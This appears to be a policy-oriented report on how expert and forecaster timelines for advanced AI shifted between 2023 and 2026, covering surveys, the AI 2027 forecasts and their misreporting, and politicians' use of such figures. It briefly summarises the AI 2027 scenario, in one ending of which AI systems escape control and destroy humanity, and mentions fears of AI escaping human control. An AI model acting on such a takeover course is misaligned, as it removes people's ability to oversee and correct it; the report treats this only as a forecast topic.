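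The apparent trend also depends on which survey the comparison starts from. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median 50% date between 2040 and 2050 from a poll in 2012 and 2013. Compared with that range, the 2023 survey's date of 2047 looks like a return to an earlier opinion. The comparison is weak because, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers, and 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who choose to work on general intelligence may well expect it sooner than other researchers do.

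A single large revision can also lead readers to expect another. Hohle and Teigen's participants typically expected a revised forecast to move again in the same direction, by between half and all of the last change. If ministers did the same with "13 years closer", they would expect the next survey to give a date between 2034 and about 2041. They would be less likely to do so if the briefing added that the date had moved by only one year in the six years before that.

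The revised estimate of 2047 also reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, so an official who quotes it at the end of 2026 is relying on opinions about three years old. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it doesn't appear to have published them.

A briefing could say most of this in a few lines: "In October 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date for tasks was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. Estimates of the risk of extinction hardly changed." This longer version takes the minister perhaps twenty seconds to read. It rightly makes the date look less certain, and it makes the shift harder to use as evidence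 of growing danger.

### Asking the same people twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects new forecasts every month from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026, the panel again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The question uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

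The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The people, the question and the 2040 deadline were the same, so the rise reflects participants changing their minds. If anything, the figures understate that change, because AI had nine months less to have its effect the second time.

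The averages don't show that participants revised their forecasts in both directions. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within a level of their first answer. It would be accurate to write in a briefing that experts now expect AI to matter more, but most of them changed their forecasts little or not at all, and some lowered them substantially. AI Impacts can't produce figures like these because it surveys different people each time.

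The panel's best-known results are its median dates for artificial general intelligence, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute did not present the question as a repeat, so there are no earlier dates to compare them with. The medians assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the experts' chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

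The panel's 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 are forecasts of different milestones by different respondents. The panel's milestone is easier in some ways, since it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. It is harder in others, since the system must be on sale and a majority of the panel must recognise it as general intelligence. A journalist could easily compare the two dates and report, without good grounds, that experts have become more cautious.

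The panel's medians also do not show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in expert forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Experts who agree on a number may also have different reasons for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some participants attribute the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expect AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff. News such as a fall in technology shares could therefore lead one expert to revise a forecast a lot and another to leave it unchanged.

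### Forecasting platforms and groups

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and change it at any time. According to Grace and her co-workers, its median date for artificial general intelligence was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The researchers' answers shifted in the same direction. It is hard to say how much of the change on Metaculus came from forecasters changing their minds, because people join and leave the site as they please. Someone who becomes excited about AI is more likely to start forecasting it, which could make the median date earlier.

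*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts that month. Sentinel's three-year shift reflects a change of mind only if both of its dates use the same definition of superhuman AI and are the same kind of date, such as a median.

Sentinel's three-year revision was smaller than the researchers' 13-year revision but larger relative to the time left. As of November 2026, moving the estimate from the middle of 2031 to the middle of 2028 cut Sentinel's remaining time from between four and five years to less than two, a reduction of more than half. The researchers' revision cut their remaining time by about a third. A government that needs two years to hire and train technical staff would have them ready in time under Sentinel's old estimate but not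 under its new one. Under either of the researchers' estimates, it would have plenty of time.

Another comparison suggests an even larger shift that may not have happened, from 2047 in the AI Impacts survey to 2030 in a survey about two years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents to the later survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Both surveys used that name for the milestone, but the later one covered only cognitive tasks, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. Epoch AI loosely describes the later survey's respondents as junior AI professionals with views that are common among people who work on AI safety. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with well under half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.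 They probably expected the milestone sooner than most researchers to begin with.

Their short-term record still gives some reason to take them seriously. Their median forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were mostly about right, although they expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue. Other groups did worse. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that he underestimated it too.

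The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar experience in the spring of 2026. Its members forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

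If experts and superforecasters keep underestimating progress, readers have some reason to expect their long-range forecasts to move earlier too. This is the kind of under-reaction that Nordhaus looked for in economic forecasts, and it would justify a little extrapolation. But 18 months is a short record, and higher test scores would close only part of the gap between today's systems and machines that can do every job. A panel could underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right, or even too early, in forecasting such machines by 2050.

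## The AI 2027 forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Surveys can show that researchers expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, but seldom why. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, publishes its reasoning along with its forecasts, so officials can learn more from its record. After April 2025, its forecasts moved later for about nine months, then earlier for most of 2026. No study has measured what officials concluded from the forecasts, but some public reactions are on record, including newspaper reports that got the revisions wrong.

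### A scenario named after its most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding and research and soon far surpass people. In one ending, the race to build such systems continues and the AI destroys humanity, while in the other the developers slow down and things go better. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures and says it aims to be accurate, not to recommend anything.

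The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, explained this on launch day in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid AI self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the 2027 date because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

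*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), the team's reply to early critics, explains the gap between mode and median. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so none belongs in the most likely story. But any of them could delay AI, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

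### The forecasts in order

The team has forecast several milestones, and has changed which one it puts first:

- A *superhuman coder*, the main milestone in April 2025, is an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.
- An *automated coder*, the main milestone from December 2025, is an AI that a company would rather keep for its coding than keep its human software engineers.
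- A *superhuman AI researcher*, the main milestone in November 2026, is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- AGI, in the team's records, means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors. These are their own views, which can differ from the output of their computer model.

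| Date of forecast | Milestone | Statistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Mode | 2027 (for the team) | 2027 (for the team) |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | Median | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Median | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
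| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | Median | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Median | End of 2028 | After 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The direction of change depends on where the table starts. According to the AI Futures Project's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was perhaps 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, then 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved about 40 years earlier since 2018, although since April 2025 it has moved later and then back.

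### Why the dates moved later

Shortly before publication, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the size of the gap between high benchmark scores and full automation of coding. In July 2025, Lifland added two years to his forecast after the team corrected errors in its model and a study found that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

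The passage of time explains only a little of this change. Kokotajlo's median was about three and a quarter years away in April 2025, if we read "2028" as the middle of that year, as the team does. By January 2026, it was almost five years away.

The largest change came from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. With Lifland's settings, the old model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed shape of the trend. The new one gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The team broke down the five-year difference roughly like this:

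| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has fully automated coding | 2 years later |
| Computing power and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year later |
| New settings, mostly for how fast coding ability grows | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of those five years came from measured progress being slower than the old settings predicted. Part of the two-year item came from fixing a bug, and part from correcting an unnoticed assumption that software improvements never get harder to find. The team wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The new date was therefore mostly a sign that the old model had been too aggressive, rather than that AI was slowing down. Officials also had reason to think the team's next model might have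 mistakes.

In April 2025 the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland published a median of 2030 because he suspected unknown errors. His personal forecast therefore moved much less than the model's. It moved to about 2032 for an automated coder, a similar but slightly easier milestone.

Kokotajlo was less comfortable with the new dates. He still felt intuitively that coding automation was less than five years away, though he mostly deferred to the model. He also wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update, in one to three months, to be "towards somewhat shorter timelines".

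This was not necessarily a mistake, since even a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision. But readers who saw only the new median missed the most useful thing he told them about the next one, which was the direction he expected it to move.

### Why the dates moved earlier again

He was right about the direction. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both men's median forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo's by about a year and a half and Lifland's by slightly more. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and newly tested systems had kept to the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, instead of the 5.5 he had previously assumed, and Lifland chose 4.5 months.

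Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at 4 months per doubling this judgement alone shortens the forecast by roughly six months. The faster doubling time saves more when more doublings remain. Ten doublings would take 55 months at the old pace and 40 at the new one.

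In August Lifland and colleagues added two more ways of estimating the date, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date, partly because its doubling time shortens.

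The team said that its timelines hadn't changed much, although Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was now about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. The team was encouraged that three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because the same people chose the settings for all three. They acknowledged in a footnote that they may have unknowingly favored their existing views.

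The August update also changed what the forecast dates meant. The AI Futures Project admitted it had been unclear about whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary material had implied that they did, while some authors were explicitly assuming that they didn't. From August on, the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That may be a sensible choice, but a minister deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know that the forecasts assume no slowdown.

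### One report and a jump to 2027

The November revision came less than three months later, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. The researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

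Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 2^0.8, which counts as 80% of a doubling. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. The 1.7 estimate also put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

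Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger speed-up in research labour. In a simple model where research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a company needs four times the labour to double that rate with the same computing power. Better software is only one source of AI progress, so doubling overall progress requires discoveries to speed up by more, perhaps two to three times. Cotra therefore estimates a labour speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally reported a labour speed-up of about twelve times.

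Cotra also thought the finding pointed to much earlier dates than the AI 2027 team had given. She works at METR but not on this project, and had not seen the unredacted report. It is useful for an official to read both her essay and the November update, but they analyze the same measurement, so they aren't independent confirmation.

The measurement is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's own effect is about 1.3 times. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so most readers can't examine the evidence behind the revision. The forecasters published the revision quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.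 A large revision was reasonable if they trusted METR, but the dates could move later again just as fast if later work lowers METR's estimate.

### How newspapers made a delay look longer

The most widely reported revision came in the winter of 2025–26. In January, the Irish Examiner reported under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and to reach superintelligence in 2034.

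The AI Futures Project published corrections to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and also mentioned the Washington Post. Some articles implied that the authors were confident of 2027. Several compared the earlier forecast's most likely year with a newer figure that was closer to a median. Several also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was showing Lifland's settings.

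These mistakes can produce a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. All the figures below come from the same month, April 2025:

| "Old" forecast of AGI | "New" forecast of AGI | Apparent delay | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mode, 2027 | Kokotajlo's median, 2028 | 1 year | None |
| Kokotajlo's median, 2028 | Lifland's median, 2031 | 3 years | None |
| Team's mode, 2027 | Lifland's median, 2031 | 4 years | None |

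A careless reporter could have announced a four-year delay on the day the scenario came out.

The website showed a third kind of number that could be confused with the others, the date the model gives when every setting is at its median. This date can differ a lot from the median of all the model's simulations. Suppose a project has two steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so the median settings give two years in total. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median for the whole project is six years.

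The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's had moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. But the "early 2030s" date for coding reflected Lifland's view, while Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029.

Headline writers also treated a timeline as a risk estimate. AI 2027 had revised its forecast of when AI would automate coding and what would follow, but it had not said that a catastrophe was now less likely. A model of coding ability can't show that by itself. A later date may give governments more time to prepare, which might lower the risk, but that would need a separate argument.

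The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame in its corrections. It called comparing a mode with a median an easy mistake to make, because it had given its new mode and old medians little prominence, and it said other readers had been confused too. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first, and published both men's medians with dates and sources, going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo. Even a reporter with little time could have avoided the worst of these errors if that record had been on the scenario's front page in April 2025.

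### Vance, Krishnan and Marcus

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critic quotes his answer to a question about pausing AI development. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The critic concludes that if the authors wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they failed completely.

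That conclusion may be too strong, since nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. But the part of his answer that the critic quotes is about the race with China, not dates. If that is what he took from the scenario, moving the median from 2028 to 2030 and back might have made no difference to him, since a revision matters to an official only if the date was one of his reasons for acting.

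The authors don't appear to have replied to Vance directly, but their later proposals address his worry. Axios describes their 2026 essay, *AI 2040*, as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. In November Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Neither proposal covers what America should do if China refuses.

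After Kokotajlo began saying "around 2030", Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, complained that a forecast called *AI 2027* should change its name. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, lists Krishnan as a former senior policy adviser on AI. His reaction is natural for a busy reader, who sees the title first and may never reach the footnotes.

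Kokotajlo said the team's dates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still". On 22 November 2025, he and his colleagues added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The note is accurate, but it came more than seven months after publication. By adding it, they also conceded part of Krishnan's point, since the note would have been unnecessary if the title had not misled some readers.

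Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, called the scenario a work of fiction. In one sense it obviously is, and "AI 2027" acknowledges this by comparing its task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. "AI 2027" argues that the attempt is still worthwhile because a concrete story raises questions that a vague one hides, and because readers can check it later.

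Critics who call the scenario "fiction" do have a serious objection, which is that a detailed story is improbable as a whole even when each step is likely. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. Readers tend to forget this when the story is vivid. The forecasters' own arithmetic about crashes, wars and unrest shows the same effect, so they and their critics largely agree on this. They disagree about whether the central claim, that AI could soon automate AI research, still holds if the details turn out wrong.

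The team has tried to test that claim by grading the scenario against events. In April 2026 it judged that reality was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. At 75%, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 rather than at the start of the year. The August grading also recorded misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and a poll measure of public worry about AI had hardly moved. Officials can use these grades to judge the forecasters before any of the big milestones arrive, although the team graded its own scenario.

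### Regular updates and a year in the title

Someone who had extended the trend in January 2026 would have been badly wrong. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025. At that pace, it would have reached late 2033 by November 2026. Instead, he and his colleagues were by then giving AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The only warning for readers who knew just the two earlier figures was Kokotajlo's remark about what he expected next.

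The dates moved later mostly because the team repaired a model, and then earlier because of faster progress and later METR's report, so the reversal does not prove that the forecasting was bad. Forecasters who revise in both directions for stated reasons are more credible in one respect than those who always move the same way, because they are harder to accuse of pushing a message. But the repairs also show that the first dates were fragile. Policymakers should plan for the possibility that this team's median will move by two years or more within a year.

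Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed with each other by more than they revised their forecasts in August. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, although they had used the same model and read the same evidence. An official who followed only Kokotajlo, the better known of the two, would have seen a forecast that looked fairly precise and missed Lifland's much wider range.

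Quarterly updates work best when each one repeats the same question, which this series has not done. The main milestone changed twice in 20 months, the condition changed in August, and the headline result in November was a probability, whereas earlier ones were medians. The changes were defensible, because the team wanted clearer definitions and because the automation of research became the more urgent question as AI took over more coding. Even so, a minister's adviser comparing April 2025 with November 2026 has to piece the comparison together from several posts. The team could fix most of this by adding to every update the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035, under an unchanged definition.

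In 2025 Diego Basch made one of several bets with the AI 2027 team, wagering $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. The milestone, deadline and judge are fixed, so later changes to the team's model can't alter what the team committed to.

The year in its title clearly helped "AI 2027" get attention. The group reported almost a million visitors within weeks, and the title is easier to remember than a probability distribution. But many readers took 2027, the year the group considered most likely, as a prediction. By the group's own figures, events would more likely than not happen later than the scenario described. When the group's medians changed, critics could cite the title against it, though the title had never stated a median.

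*Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, the November 2026 update, has a title that invites the same misunderstanding again. The update gives better than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. There is still a real chance that the year ends without one, and headlines about a delayed doomsday would then be easy to write. A subtitle with the median and the range would be easy to add.

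*AI 2027* was a forecast of when superintelligence might arrive. *AI 2040*, by the same authors, is a proposal for when it should arrive, but someone who saw only the titles could easily conclude that the authors had moved their forecast by 13 years.

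## How politicians have used changing AI forecasts

Politicians who quote an AI forecast usually want money, or want to pass or stop a law. Their speeches and testimony show which numbers they picked and what they asked for, but rarely what changed their minds. We can prove from a transcript that someone cited a forecast, and from the dates that a policy move followed. To prove that the forecast caused the move, we would need something like an early draft, or an official's account of changing a plan because the forecast had changed. No such document has come to light for the cases below.

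### From "some expect" to "we expect"

At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She didn't say who expected this or whether she agreed.

On 20 May, von der Leyen used the forecast again in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She said that when governments negotiated the current EU budget in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

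The two speeches gave nearly the same date, since a year from February 2025 ends in early 2026. But the second speech replaced "some" with "we" and added a starting point of 2050, so it presented a revision of about 24 years instead of a single forecast.

The Commission's two dates, 2050 and "next year", probably did not come from the same source, since press accounts don't trace the 2050 figure to anyone. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers forecast machines that can do every task by 2061 when asked in 2016 and by 2047 when asked in 2023. If the Commission had followed researchers, it would have moved its date 14 years earlier, which would still have been two decades later than "next year". If the 2050 date came from researchers and "next year" came from company heads, most of the 24-year change reflects a difference in views between the two groups.

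Her critics and the press then changed the claim further. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) replaced "approach" with "reach". Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* quoted her correctly but presented the remark as a claim about machines that surpass humans. Walsh's *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem* (2025) also used "reach", and wrongly dated her May speech to November.

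| Version | Who expects it | What AI will do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, February 2025 | "Some" | Approach human reasoning | Within a year |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | "We" | Approach human reasoning | Next year |
| MLex, November 2025 | Von der Leyen | Reach human-level reasoning | By next year |
| Combs, headline, November 2025 | Von der Leyen | Superintelligence | No date |
| Walsh, November 2025 | Von der Leyen | Reach human levels of reasoning | 2026 |

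### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the May speech. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. Three of them run companies that profit from AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

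On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists, and more than 200 academics had signed it within a few days. A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), quotes the main passages. The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and said repeating them damaged Europe's credibility. They asked von der Leyen to retract the sentence and get independent scientific advice. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, they also argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.

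In the passage about her sources, the signatories named the three executives but left out Bengio, which makes the Commission's list look more commercial than it was. The Commission did include him, but that doesn't show that he ever gave "next year" as a date. Her speechwriters may not have used the list at all. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the ICCL's finding that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT. The Commission replied that its staff use AI with human oversight. The link is consistent with someone compiling the list after the question arrived, but a clerk may also have just used ChatGPT to look up an article he already knew.

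The executives' financial interest is a good reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Todd found company leaders only a little too optimistic. He says readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. If we stretch "within a year" the same way, the Paris forecast becomes February 2026 to February 2028. Hobbhahn (2026) notes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a machine-verified resolution of Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Nobody can score "approach human reasoning" without a definition, but 2026 looks much less foolish now than it did to the signatories. Their better complaint was that she had presented other people's forecast as the Commission's own.

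The Commission didn't retract anything. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, its spokesperson denied that it was forecasting human-level AI for the following year. The spokesperson said the Commission meant only that AI was advancing faster than people had predicted, and that planners should prepare for different scenarios.

On this reading, von der Leyen was reporting a general shift towards shorter timelines, not making her own prediction. Surveys and forecasting websites had indeed both moved to earlier dates. But the reading is harder to reconcile with her words, "we expect this to happen already next year", which specify who expects the event and when. She could have argued just as strongly about the budget if she had told the conference that timelines had become much shorter and that experts still disagreed by decades.

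### Did the forecast shape the EU budget?

That argument was about budget flexibility. She said governments had fixed 90% of the current budget in advance, and less than 4% was available for flexible use. After the AI forecast, she said nobody can know how far innovation will have gone by the time the next budget, for 2028 to 2034, ends.

So she used the revision mainly as evidence that long-range forecasts fail. This is a sensible use of a forecast's history, and the latest number alone couldn't have provided that evidence. Her argument also doesn't depend on the new forecast being right. If "next year" turned out to be as wrong as "2050", that would be another reason not to commit seven years of spending in advance.

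On 16 July 2025 the Commission followed with a proposed budget of €2 trillion, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*.

There is very little evidence that the AI forecast caused this. *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues* (Strupczewski, 2025) lists AI among her reasons, alongside geopolitical tension, a trade war and extreme weather. Euronews (2025) attributed the proposal largely to her first-term experience, and much of her speech described how the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis had strained the old budget. Any of these would have justified more flexibility without AI. In November, the Commission disowned the date but kept defending flexible planning in the same terms, which is hard to explain if the plan had depended on the date.

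The Paris speech is an even weaker case. Von der Leyen announced €50 billion for AI investment, on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged, and promised to cut red tape. She mentioned the forecast in her opening remarks, but her argument for the money was based on Europe's competitiveness and its industrial data. Work on a package that size probably also began long before anyone wrote the speech.

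Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two signatories of the letter, think that such forecasts do steer policy. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* points to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says the next frontier models are expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". This is better evidence than a speech because the forecast appears in the policy document itself. The article also quotes Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as saying that machines now surpass human intelligence, which is a claim about the present rather than a forecast.

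However, their examples of cost don't show that a belief in AGI caused the spending. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen gave either speech. The EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years could reflect a belief in AGI, but it could also reflect ordinary demand for computing or a wish to depend less on American firms.

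### Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who had become President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". By "Doomers" he meant people who expect AI to escape human control. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, sets out his evidence:

- Five American companies kept overtaking one another and their best models had similar test scores, whereas the doomers had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind.
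- Open-source models offered 80–90% of the ability of the best models at 10–20% of the cost.
- Start-ups were building specialised products on top of general models, so no single system was taking all the work.
- Models still needed people to prompt them and check their output, and they were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

The first three points are about who controls AI. They count against a scenario in which one company's system suddenly pulls far ahead, but they are little help in predicting when AI will reach any particular level. Only the fourth is relevant to timelines, and it described AI as it was that summer.

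When Sacks posted, the most likely year in *AI 2027*, the best-known early forecast, was still more than 16 months away, and its authors' median estimates were even later. Suppose a believer in rapid AI had put the chance of a takeoff before August 2025 at 2%, and a sceptic had put it at zero. If an official initially thought the two equally likely to be right, the absence of a takeoff by then should have lowered her trust in the believer from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 1), or 49.5%.

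Lichtenberg offered some counterevidence, mostly to Sacks's claim that fears of job losses were overblown. One employment consultancy found that layoffs jumped by 140% in July 2025, and it linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". This is only one month of data, and it has no bearing on whether AI will escape control.

Events over the next year challenged Sacks's argument more seriously. Todd found that progress outran most forecasts. Hobbhahn wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Sacks's point about human supervision was reasonable in August 2025, but it was soon out of date, and he had not said when readers should check it again.

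His point about competition has held up better, but his opponents draw the opposite conclusion from it. Kokotajlo also describes a close race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and thinks it will make both careless. Policymakers can't tell from a revised date whether rivalry keeps AI companies in check or pushes them to cut corners.

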